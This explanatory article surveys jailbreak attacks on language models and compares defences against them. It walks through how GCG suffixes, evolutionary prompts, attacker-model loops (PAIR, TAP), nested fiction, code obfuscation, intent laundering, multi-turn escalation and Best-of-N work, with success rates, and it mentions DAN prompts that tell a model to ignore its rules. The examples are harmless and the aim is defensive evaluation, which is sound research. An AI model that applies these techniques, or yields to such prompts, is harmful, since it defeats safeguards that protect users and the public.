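# Which defences work against which jailbreak attacks on language models

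## How a jailbreak works and where a defence can act

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse, such as working instructions for a phishing site. Researchers have been publishing jailbreaks and defences against them since 2023. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), lists 34 attacks and 20 defences. The defences differ mainly in whether they act on the text of the request, on the numbers a model computes while processing it, or on the answer. Which attacks a defence can stop depends a good deal on where it acts, so it helps to first follow a single request through a chat system.

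### From request to answer

A language model receives a chat as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Software builds the sequence by joining three kinds of text: the system prompt, in which the company running the service sets out how the model should behave; the user turn, which holds the request; and the assistant turn, which holds the model's answer. In a longer conversation, user and assistant turns alternate.

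Special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, two chat models built on the same base model can use different markers, and either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. Many formats end the prompt with a marker that opens the assistant turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying, because it only continues a sequence. Some formats, including Gemma 2's, have no slot for a system prompt, so *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) tested Gemma 2 without one, while Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 had a system prompt asking for safe and honest answers.

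The model processes the sequence in layers, often a few dozen. Each layer computes an activation, a vector of typically several thousand numbers, for every token position. The model uses the last layer's activation at the last position to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again to get the next token. The choice usually involves chance, so the same request can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

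Layers pass information between positions through a mechanism called attention. In these models the attention is causal: a position receives information from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones. If h(l, t) is the activation at layer l and position t, then

h(l, t) = f( h(l−1, 1), h(l−1, 2), …, h(l−1, t) )

where f stands for the computation in layer l. Nothing from position t+1 onwards enters. An activation in the middle of a prompt therefore cannot reflect how the prompt ends, and this is why defences that work on activations often use the last few positions. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* defines two of them, the final token of the attacker's message and the end-of-turn marker after it. Causal attention also sets a limit on such defences. Whatever the model goes on to write, the activations over the prompt stay exactly as they were, so they hold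 no trace of the answer.

### Refusal training

A model trained only on general text will continue a harmful request much as it would any other. Developers teach it to refuse in a later stage of training. They collect harmful requests with suitable refusals and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that define it, until a refusal becomes the likely continuation. They may also have people or other models rate answers, then train the model to produce answers like the higher-rated ones. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, describe this training as effective in many cases but not foolproof.

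Refusal training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) offer this hypothesis in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They gave Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without a jailbreak. For half of the requests, a second model that graded the answers judged at least one of the hundred to be harmful. This is weak evidence about current models because Llama 2-7B is small and old.

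### Five places to act

Outside training, the path of a request leaves five places for a defence:

1. **The prompt's text.** A text filter (a fixed rule or a classifier) or a guard model (a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe) checks the request and can block it before the main model runs.
2. **The prompt's wording.** Software changes the prompt, for instance by paraphrasing it or adding a safety reminder, and passes the new version on.
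3. **Activations at the end of the prompt.** A probe, which is a small classifier, reads them for signs of a harmful request, or activation steering changes them so as to make a refusal more likely.
4. **Activations during the answer.** A probe reads the activations at each new token, and the system can halt the answer midway and put a refusal in its place.
5. **The answer's text.** A filter or guard model checks what the model has written, either in stages or once it is complete.

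A prompt-time defence makes its decision before the model generates the first new token, while a response-time defence bases its decision on the answer. Steering can be a prompt-time defence even though it often continues while the model writes, because the decision to steer may come before the answer begins.

Checks on text need only the model's input and output, so a company that rents a model over the internet can add them itself. Defences on activations need access to the model's internals, so in practice only the developer and people running a model with public weights can use them. These defences can add little computation because the model computes its activations anyway, whereas a guard model is another language model that has to run on each request.

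### What the attacker has access to

The same distinction applies to attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) sets out three levels of access:

- **The full model.** The attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the prompt would alter the probability of a given answer.
- **Replies with output probabilities.** The attacker can send any prompt and gets back the scores for possible next tokens, which show whether a failed attempt came close.
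- **Replies only.** The attacker gets the finished text.

Anyone has the first level of access to a model with public weights. An attacker can also develop a prompt on such a model and then try it on a closed one.

Attackers at more than one of these levels may also be able to write the start of the assistant turn, which is called prefilling. Anyone who runs an open model can do it, since the turn is just more tokens. For a model behind a commercial interface, the provider decides whether to allow it, and policies have changed. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older help page, recommends prefilling to control the format of an answer. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, a request that contains a prefilled answer returns an error with Claude Fable 5.1, as it already did with Fable 5.

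Published test results for a defence apply only to attackers with the kind of access the test assumed. For example, Xu and colleagues cover attackers with and without access to the model's weights but exclude prefilling, so a good score on their benchmark is not evidence that a defence works against prefilling.

### Measures

Take n harmful requests, each turned into an attack. For request i, let P = 1 if the defence flags the prompt, A = 1 if it flags the answer, and J = 1 if the judge (the rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful) finds the answer harmful. Each is 0 otherwise. Xin and colleagues use definitions of this form:

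- attack success rate = ΣJ / n
- detection rate on prompts = ΣP / n
- detection rate on answers = ΣA / n
- pass rate = Σ(1 − P)(1 − A) / n

For m harmless requests there is one more:

- false positive rate = (harmless requests that the defence flags or blocks) / m

The pass rate is easy to misread because it counts every attack the filter missed, including those that didn't get a harmful answer. When Xin and colleagues ran AutoDAN, an attack that evolves prompts by trial and selection, against Llama 2-7B, the attack success rate without any filter was 17%. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 38% of the prompts and 11% of the answers, for a pass rate of 57%. The model therefore gave no harmful answer in most of the cases that passed. An attack succeeds against the whole system only if it passes both the prompt and answer checks and the judge finds the answer harmful. Here, at most 17% of requests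 can meet those conditions.

An attack success rate means little without a false positive rate. Suppose that one defence refuses every input, while another lets 8 of 100 attacks succeed and blocks 2 of 100 harmless questions. The first has the better attack success rate, 0%, but makes the system unusable. Milder versions of this problem occur in real experiments. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* reports on one such defence, which places an example of a refused attack in front of every prompt.

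In this 2026 paper, the share of harmless questions that models answered fell from 73% to 41% according to one judge and from 68% to 47% according to another. Harmful answers to new attacks fell by about as much as answers to harmless questions, so the defence mostly made the models refuse more often, whether or not a request was harmful.

A filter's usefulness also depends on how common attacks are. If 10 of every 10,000 requests to a service are attacks, a filter that flags 90% of attacks and only 1% of harmless requests would flag 9 attacks and about 100 harmless requests.

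Reports of attack success also have to include the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 1%, that is about 60% after 90 attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that rated one attack better than another, with success rates of 89% and 31%, after allowing the first attack 392 answers per request and the second attack only one.

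### Judges

Every attack success rate also depends on the judge. The simplest kind, a keyword judge, looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without them as a success. A model judge is a language model instructed to assess the answer. The benchmark paper *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) showed that earlier automated judges greatly overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human ratings, and its instructions for model judges are now common. Under these instructions, a refusal scores 0. The judge rates any other answer from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, and the score is (s + c − 2) / 8.

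The two kinds of judge can disagree almost completely. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data and tried them on three models. A keyword judge counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes (96.0%), while a model judge following the StrongREJECT instructions counted 4 (2.7%). This is partly because 31 of the 50 final answers they reviewed from one model only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help. Which automated judge is stricter also depends on the attack. For an attack built on nested fiction, a trained classifier found no successes, while the model judge found 56 in 150.

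Keyword judges do better at ranking models. Across 79 models, *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* reports an average attack success rate of 51% with a keyword judge and 23% with a model judge, but the two judges ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.87). This agreement helps little in working out which defence stops which attack, because Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of attacks changed with the judge.

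Model judges also make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. The best, JADES, splits a request into sub-questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of one set of 400 answers and wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. JADES's developers also built that set, but JADES came first on the other set too. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did worse. On 330 answers with outright refusals removed, more than a third of those it labelled as jailbreaks were failed attacks according to the human labels. A judge's accuracy also varies with the set of answers it scores. The HarmBench judge agreed with people on 88.3% of Mu's first set, but on 82.0% of the answers in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026).

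Errors of this size matter most when a defence works well. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for single attempts:

expected measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it miscounts) × (1 − α)

where α is the true attack success rate. Take a defence with α = 1% and a judge that recognises 90% of real successes and miscounts 5.8% of failures. The measured rate will be about 6.6%, nearly all of it judge error. The errors need not be equal across systems, either. In an example from the same paper, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. A defence that changes the style of a model's answers could produce a gap like that without changing how many are harmful.

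### Small samples

Many tests of defences use only a few dozen attacks of each type, and a result of zero successes then looks more impressive than it is. The usual 95% error bar for a proportion p̂ from n samples is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). At p̂ = 0 it has no width at all, as if the test had proved the defence perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend other methods below a few hundred samples, among them the Wilson interval. With z = 1.96, it runs between

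[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 0 successes in 40 attempts, this gives a range from 0% to 8.8%, so a defence that stopped all 40 attacks might still let through about one in eleven. For 4 successes in 40, the range is roughly 4% to 23%. This overlaps the first range, so a test of this size cannot reliably separate the two defences. Getting the upper limit below 1% takes about 400 attempts with no successes.

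In the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the Wilson interval and the closely related Jeffreys interval did best on small sets of yes-or-no results. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a jailbreak study with 5,000 runs per estimate, uses Wilson intervals because they remain valid near 0% and 100%, where attack success rates tend to be when defences or attacks are strong. All of these intervals account only for sampling error, not for a judge's systematic errors, which more samples do not reduce.

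## Attack families and the traces they leave

Jailbreaks differ in how much access the attacker needs and in how they change the request, but most leave the harmful goal in place. In *DoubtProbe*, a paper proposing a defence, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that many attacks only reorganise the information in a request, so the model can still recover the goal while it writes. A defender may therefore detect either the goal or the disguise.

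To compare the attacks, imagine a model whose developer trained it to refuse one harmless request: "Explain how to bake a lemon cake."

### Gradient-based suffixes

GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, leaves the request as it is and adds a suffix. The model would see the cake request followed by about 20 tokens of apparent gibberish. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) choose the suffix to make the model begin its answer with a particular phrase, such as "Sure, here is how to bake a lemon cake". If x is the prompt with its suffix and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of that opening, the search minimises

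L(x) = − Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to H

L falls as the opening becomes more likely. There are far too many possible suffixes to try them all, so the search uses gradients to narrow the choice:

1. Start with 20 placeholder tokens.
2. For each position, use the gradient to list the 256 replacement tokens that look most likely to lower L.
3. Draw 512 single-token replacements at random from these lists and compute L exactly for each.
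4. Keep the best one and repeat, 500 times in all.

The gradient-based attack runs about 256,000 candidate prompts through the model and needs the model's weights to compute the gradients. It gets past refusal because a model that has begun by agreeing usually goes on to answer. Prefilling exploits this tendency more directly.

On Llama 2-7B, a single suffix developed on 25 harmful requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones. Zou and colleagues also tried suffixes from open models on closed ones, counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. They succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Running the search for longer eventually made the suffixes transfer less well, probably because they became too specific to the models used to develop them.

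The suffix is easy to notice by its perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text and is high for gibberish. In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured an average perplexity of 1,532 for GCG prompts developed on Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, against 23 for a handwritten jailbreak. The harmful request also stays in plain words that a guard model can read.

### Evolutionary search

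AutoDAN tries to get the same kind of opening from the model's reply as GCG does, but it searches among fluent texts. It starts from a handwritten jailbreak and has a language model write variations. It keeps the variations that make the opening most likely, and changes the others by swapping words and sentences between them or having the language model rewrite them. In the example, the cake request would follow several paragraphs telling the model to play a character with no rules.

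The attacker needs to know the probability the model gives to the opening of the reply, so Liu and colleagues ran the search on open models. On Llama 2-7B, the handwritten starting prompt succeeded on 2.3% of requests according to a keyword judge, GCG on 45.4% and AutoDAN on 60.8%. AutoDAN's prompts also transferred better than GCG's. Those developed on Llama 2 worked on 73% of requests to Vicuna, compared with 14% for GCG's.

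AutoDAN prompts for Vicuna had an average perplexity of only 46, so they read much like ordinary text, but they resemble each other. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 17 attacks in *JailbreakRadar* and found that those starting from handwritten prompts produce little variety, which makes them easier for defences to catch.

### Prompts written by another model

PAIR and TAP need only the target's replies and a second language model to write the attacks. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, which gives this attacker model the harmful goal and a suggested strategy (an appeal to logic, an appeal to authority or role-play). The attacker model then writes a prompt. It might, for example, turn the cake request into an urgent message from the head of a cookery school. The target answers and a judge assesses the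 answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, answer and verdict, and tries again.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these loops for up to three rounds each, so PAIR used at most 90 queries. It succeeded on 73% of requests to Gemini Pro, 48% to GPT-4, 4% to Llama 2 and none to Claude 2.

TAP, from *Tree of Attacks* by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), writes several variations of the attack prompt in each round. An evaluator model discards unpromising variations before they reach the target, then scores the target's responses and keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. Most of the gain came from writing several variations. With only one per round, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%.

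Neither attack depends on one fixed weakness, because the loop continues until it finds a framing that works on the target or runs out of tries. The prompts are fluent and varied, and Chu and colleagues found that defences weaken them less than they weaken prompts built from handwritten seeds. A series of similar failed requests is another possible trace, but PAIR sends each request without the earlier history, so a provider would have to compare separate conversations to notice the series.

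### Role-play and nested fiction

Role-play attacks need no search. DeepInception (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a single prompt that asks for a story whose characters create their own stories. The prompt gives the forbidden goal to the characters, so in the example, people in a story within a story would discuss how to bake the cake.

Li and colleagues took the idea from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, but their explanation also works without the analogy. Let X be the prompt, S the story and H the harmful content inside it. Then

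p(S, H | X) = p(S | X) × p(H | S, X)

A model may readily write the story, which makes the first factor large. The harmful details are a natural continuation of the story, so the second factor can also be large, even if the model would almost never produce H in reply to a direct request.

Li and colleagues report a harmfulness rate of 46.4% on GPT-4o. The lowest rate in their comparisons is 20%, apparently the score of an attack that fails completely, so the 46.4% is not an attack success rate. On a second set of requests, GPT-4o scored 22.8%, close to that minimum, and automated follow-up questions raised the rate to 57.4%. Much of the attack's effect on the second set therefore came from continuing the conversation.

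Older role-play prompts work on some models but not others. Chu and colleagues tested AIM, a popular handwritten prompt that circulated online, and found that it succeeded on every request to DeepSeek-V3 and on none to Llama 3-8B. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 39% of the same questions without any jailbreak, so the prompt made it refuse more. A well-known prompt can become a sign of an attack. Newly written fiction is harder to recognise because it reads naturally, although a guard model may still detect the characters' goal.

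### Obfuscation and encoding

These attacks change the form of a request and rely on the model to work out what it means. *CodeChameleon* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model first recognises the intent of a request and then responds. An attack must hide the intent from the first step while leaving it recoverable in the second.

CodeChameleon reorders the words of the request and places them in a code-completion task, with code for restoring their order. The cake request would look like a programming exercise containing a jumbled list of words. The attack succeeded on 86.6% of requests to a late-2023 version of GPT-4. Leaving out the restoring code lowered the success rate on three Llama 2 models by 31 to 47 percentage points, which supports the second half of the hypothesis. The models rarely restored the exact words, but according to a model judge they recovered the meaning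 about nine times in ten.

CodeChameleon worked less well on Vicuna, which Lv and colleagues attribute to Vicuna's weaker coding ability. If they are right, a model can become more vulnerable as it gets better at code, unless its refusal training covers code-formatted requests.

Two related attacks need less decoding. ReNeLLM, from *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2023), has a language model reword the request and then nests it in another task, such as completing a piece of code. The paper's attention maps are at best suggestive evidence that nesting changes which part of the prompt the model prioritises, because they do not establish what caused an answer. *DrAttack* (2024) splits a request into phrases that look harmless separately. For example, the model might receive "bake", "lemon" and "cake" as separate items, with a task that requires combining them.

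In all three attacks, the prompt contains the harmful meaning, but a defence has to reconstruct it. A defence can detect the unusual structure without decoding the prompt, but that structure alone is a poor reason to block a request, since programmers routinely send code and fragments of text.

### Harmful requests without alarming words

Many attack success rates are measured on test sets whose requests are unusually easy to recognise. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examined two of the most common sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and found many phrases that few real attackers would use, such as "without getting caught". In AdvBench, more than 45% of the 520 entries are near-copies of another entry.

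They then had a language model replace alarming expressions in the requests with neutral ones and move real people and institutions into an invented setting, such as a game world. If "cake" were an alarming word, the request might ask how a game character could prepare a sweet citrus loaf. The attacker needs only a language model and a few worked examples.

On AdvBench, these changes raised the average attack success rate across ten models from 3.86% to 87.54%. The HarmBench average was 10.55% before the changes and 79.10% after them. When the language model could also learn from its failed versions, success reached 90% to 100% on every model within a few rounds, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. These results assume that a model judge correctly decided when an answer about an invented setting would be of practical use in the real one. Still, the size of the increase suggests that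 refusal depends heavily on wording. Zou and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2023, when one of them got nearly all of the remaining requests past GPT-3.5 by spending up to 30 seconds rewording each.

Intent laundering leaves fluent text with few suspicious words, so a defender has to recognise from the prompt or the answer what the answer would be useful for. The attack also casts doubt on defences tested only on AdvBench, since a filter could score well there by reacting to vocabulary.

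### Escalation over several turns

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack that spreads the request over a conversation. The attacker begins with a general question, then asks for more detail about something in the model's last reply. For the cake, the attacker might ask about the history of desserts, then about one the model mentioned, and finally how cooks made it. If the model refuses, the attacker edits the last question and tries again.

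Russinovich and colleagues attribute Crescendo's success to a model's tendency to continue patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially its own. Each step is small, and much of the harmful context comes from the model's replies rather than the attacker's messages. In manual tests with up to four attempts per task, Crescendo succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of chat system and task. The tasks ranged from a profane rant to instructions for making drugs, so the successes varied in seriousness.

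A filter that checks one message at a time may detect nothing harmful. The model's answer is a better place to check, since an output filter was triggered in two of the successful cases on Google's Gemini service. A defence could also check the whole conversation for a steady movement towards a forbidden subject.

### Repeated sampling of variants

Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, and sends new versions until one gets a harmful answer. The cake request would arrive many times with different misspellings. The attacker only needs to see the replies and have a way to recognise success. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked three small, undefended open models and got harmful answers for 62% to 92% of requests within 100 tries.

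Best-of-N jailbreaking works largely by chance. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that successful text prompts worked again only about 30% of the time when resent with the usual sampling randomness. A defender can see the odd spelling and the large number of attempts. Blocking one successful string achieves little, but the request usually remains readable, so a defence that recognises it could stop most of the variants.

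### Differences inside the model

A defence that reads activations may catch one attack and miss another if the two affect the activations differently. Xu and colleagues compared successful prompts from several attacks. In an early layer, each attack's prompts formed their own cluster. In a late layer, the jailbreaks all lay in a region away from the harmless prompts, which suggests that one probe could cover many attacks. The early clusters may mostly reflect format, since a code exercise and a story would probably differ there even if both were harmless.

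They also compared successful and failed prompts from the same attack. For most attacks, the difference was largest in the final layers. PAIR and Best-of-N showed a sharp change near the output, while for Multijail, which translates requests into other languages, the difference grew gradually from the middle layers onwards.

These comparisons do not show whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and answered anyway. The difference matters because a probe for harm can help only if the model represents the harm somewhere. CodeChameleon is designed to prevent recognition, whereas GCG leaves the request in plain words and pushes the model towards agreeing. Refusal can fail even when nothing is hidden. When Lv and colleagues prefilled an agreeing opening after unencoded requests, Llama 2 models gave harmful answers in 88% to 99% of cases.

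Protection learned from single prompts may not carry over well to multi-turn attacks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, on a model with circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the activations associated with harmful output. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, while an earlier study had found an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks. The automated judge made some mistakes, so the researchers repeated five of the attacks by hand, but the gap is large.

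### Which attacks still work

Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks on ten models. Their attack success rates for the newest models show how uneven progress has been:

| Attack | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 68.5% | 79.5% | 27.0% | 81.0% |
| ActorBreaker (multi-turn) | 53.0% | 35.5% | 25.0% | 64.5% |
| PAIR | 16.5% | 14.0% | 54.5% | 80.0% |
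| DrAttack | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| Best-of-N | 3.5% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 10.0% |

Nested tasks and multi-turn conversations worked on all four models, and PAIR still worked well on two. DrAttack had almost stopped working on the three closed models. The low figures for Best-of-N are harder to interpret because its success depends on how many tries the attacker makes. Intent laundering has the most recent strong results, but even Gemini 3 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models may resist it better.

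GCG and AutoDAN now serve mainly as benchmarks. They remain a concern for models with public weights, though the evidence for this is modest. In Chu and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded on 51% of requests to Llama 3-8B, only 12 percentage points more than asking directly. The single-prompt version of DeepInception is also mostly a benchmark, given its scores on GPT-4o. CodeChameleon's published results are for models from 2023, but ReNeLLM's success suggests that hiding a request in another task still works.

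### Traces by attack

The entries below follow from how each attack changes the request. They list traces a defence could look for, but existing defences may not detect all of them.

| Attack | Unnatural text | Harmful meaning in the prompt | Harmful meaning only in the answer | Harm spread over turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes, the suffix | Yes, in plain words | No | No |
| AutoDAN | No | Yes, in plain words | No | No |
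| PAIR, TAP | No | Usually, reworded | Sometimes | No |
| DeepInception | No | Yes, as the characters' goal | No | Only with follow-up questions |
| CodeChameleon | Yes, jumbled words in code | Yes, after decoding | No | No |
| ReNeLLM | Sometimes | Yes, inside another task | No | No |
| DrAttack | Yes, separate fragments | Yes, once joined | No | No |
| Intent laundering | No | Yes, without alarming words | Sometimes | No |
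| Crescendo | No | Rarely in a single message | Often | Yes |
| Best-of-N | Yes, odd spelling | Yes, usually readable | No | No, but many separate attempts |

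## Text filters and prompt rewriting

The simplest defences check or rewrite text without looking inside the model. The earliest, from 2023, targeted GCG suffixes, which often stop working when a few characters change.

### Defences against gibberish suffixes

A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a prompt is. For a prompt with tokens x₁ to x_n,

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ), summed over i = 1 to n

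where p is the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. The filter blocks any prompt above a threshold. Because the formula averages over the whole prompt, a long ordinary passage can mask a short strange one, so some filters score short stretches of text separately.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in a standard test set. On Vicuna-13B, the filter flagged 96% of GCG prompts and cut the attack's success rate from 89% to 3%. It flagged no prompts from the other eight attacks. On Llama 3-8B, for which the researchers developed separate suffixes, 62% of the GCG prompts passed the filter even though they contained gibberish.

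The filter also reacts to languages that its scoring model handles poorly. In Chu and colleagues' tests, it lowered the success rate of requests translated into Zulu from 30% to 4%. This was probably because the model scored Zulu itself as improbable, in which case the filter would also block harmless questions in Zulu.

In a paraphrasing defence, a language model rewords the prompt before the target model receives it. A gibberish suffix tends to disappear because it has no meaning to preserve. Role-play attacks survive because a faithful paraphrase keeps both the story and its forbidden subject. Rewording can also damage legitimate requests, such as a question about the exact wording of a contract.

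SmoothLLM makes random changes instead:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and change some characters at random in each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Check each answer for stock refusal phrases.
4. Take a majority vote, and return an answer that agrees with it.

Suppose that an attack still works on a changed copy with probability a, independently for each copy. With five copies, it wins the vote with probability

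10a³(1 − a)² + 5a⁴(1 − a) + a⁵

This is about 6% for a fragile suffix with a = 20% and about 99% for a role-play prompt with a = 90%. Voting therefore suppresses attacks that usually fail after a few typos and makes those that usually survive more reliable. On Vicuna-13B, Wang and colleagues found that SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 89% to 14%, but AutoDAN's only from 66% to 52%.

SmoothLLM came last in their ranking of defences on Llama 3-8B because the success rate of ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack, rose from 23% without a defence to 89% with SmoothLLM. It is not obvious how SmoothLLM's random typos could help an attacker that much, so the cause may be how the test software handled conversations. Across the other eight attacks, the average success rate was 23.0% with SmoothLLM and 23.8% without it, so the defence made little difference on this model. Yin and colleagues also found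 that responses took about 14 times as long with SmoothLLM as without a defence.

Erase-and-check, another defence from 2023, deletes tokens from the prompt and runs a safety classifier on what remains. The version for suffixes removes one token at a time from the end, up to a set maximum, and blocks the prompt if the classifier flags any of the shortened prompts. If the suffix is no longer than that maximum, one of the shortened prompts is the original request, so the defence blocks the attack whenever the classifier flags that request as harmful.

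Erase-and-check's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its classifier. Chu and colleagues found that the defence lowered GCG's success rate only from 57% to 46%, perhaps because many of their questions were so mild that they looked harmless even without a suffix. It lowered AutoDAN's success rate from 70% to 1%. Since AutoDAN doesn't rely on a suffix, the classifier was probably flagging the handwritten jailbreak text.

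### Reminders and delimiters

A self-reminder surrounds the user's message with instructions to act responsibly and refuse harmful requests. It needs no second model, but it relies on the model under attack to identify harmful requests.

The measured effect of self-reminders varies widely between studies. Chu and colleagues averaged over up to nine models and found that a self-reminder lowered the success rate of each of 16 attacks by only 3 to 9 percentage points. Yin and colleagues tested a reminder on one larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, and found bigger effects on some attacks. PAIR's success rate fell from 45% to 24%, and that of an attack based on random search fell from 83% to 21%. Five of the nine models Chu and colleagues used have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and may follow such instructions less well. Yin and colleagues also used prompts prepared in advance, so the attacks could not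 adapt to the reminder.

The reminder hardly reduced the success of role-play attacks, even on the larger model. DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a family of handwritten prompts that tell the model to play a character without restrictions, succeeded on 43% of requests without a defence and 40% with the reminder. These prompts already tell the model to ignore its rules, so a model that follows them is likely to ignore the reminder too.

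Stronger wording helps somewhat. In the same tests, goal prioritisation, which tells the model to put safety above helpfulness, cut PAIR's success rate to 4% and DAN's to 33%, but the model also refused 8% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from none. Placing examples of refusals before the prompt did not help against PAIR, which succeeded on 49% of requests, slightly more than without any defence.

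Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft researchers, can help against prompt injection, in which a third party hides commands in a document. It marks text from outside sources, such as a web page the model has to summarise, by putting delimiters around it, inserting a character between the words or encoding the whole passage. The system prompt then tells the model not to follow instructions inside the marked text. Spotlighting does not suit ordinary jailbreaks, because the user writes the harmful request and the model is supposed to follow the user's instructions. Marking the user's message as data would either change nothing or stop the chatbot from doing what users ask.

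### How guard models differ by attack

Meta's Llama Guard labels a text as safe or unsafe, often with the category of harm. WildGuard separately classifies whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the model refused. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a label. Meta's Prompt Guard is a much smaller classifier that looks for signs of an attack rather than harmful subjects.

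Wang and colleagues tested these guards on Vicuna-13B, a weakly protected model from 2023. Most attacks on it succeed without a guard, which makes it useful for measuring how many a guard stops. The columns show whether the guard checked the prompt or the answer, and the cells give the attack success rate with the guard in place.

| Attack | No guard | Prompt Guard (prompt) | Llama Guard (prompt) | WildGuard (prompt) | WildGuard (answer) | GuardReasoner (prompt) | GuardReasoner (answer) |
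|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompts | 47% | 0% | 19% | 1% | 7% | 0% | 5% |
| GCG | 89% | 2% | 37% | 1% | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| AutoDAN | 66% | 24% | 46% | 1% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 82% | 2% | 81% | 1% | 41% | 4% | 48% |
| TAP | 53% | 57% | 63% | 4% | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| DrAttack | 78% | 77% | 65% | 33% | 9% | 15% | 4% |
| MultiJail (Bengali) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 19% | 19% | 6% | 6% |
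| ActorAttack | 24% | 24% | 22% | 15% | 17% | 14% | 10% |
| X-Teaming | 96% | 98% | 97% | 92% | 93% | 94% | 90% |

Whether WildGuard works better on prompts or on answers depends on the attack. DrAttack splits the request into fragments, so WildGuard did better when it checked the answer, where the harmful content is whole again. LLM-Fuzzer mutates handwritten jailbreaks, and its prompts still resemble known ones. WildGuard recognised nearly all of these prompts, but let 41% through when it checked answers instead. LLM-Fuzzer sends up to 200 queries, and the researchers ran it separately against each defended system, so it may have kept searching until it found answers that WildGuard missed.

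They also ran TAP and X-Teaming from scratch for each defence, and TAP's results vary a lot by chance. The perplexity filter flagged none of TAP's prompts, so it had no effect on the system, yet TAP succeeded on 83% of requests with the filter and 53% without it. TAP's higher success rate with Llama Guard is therefore no evidence that Llama Guard makes the attack easier. WildGuard reduced TAP's success rate to 4%, which is too large a drop to explain by chance variation.

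Multi-turn attacks succeeded most often. X-Teaming uses several cooperating language models to plan a conversation and revise it when it fails, and no guard reduced its success rate below 90%. With GuardReasoner's prompt check, attack success averaged 15.6% across all nine attack types, but only 5.8% when X-Teaming was excluded. The answer checks had access to the conversation as well as the latest reply, but that wasn't enough to stop X-Teaming.

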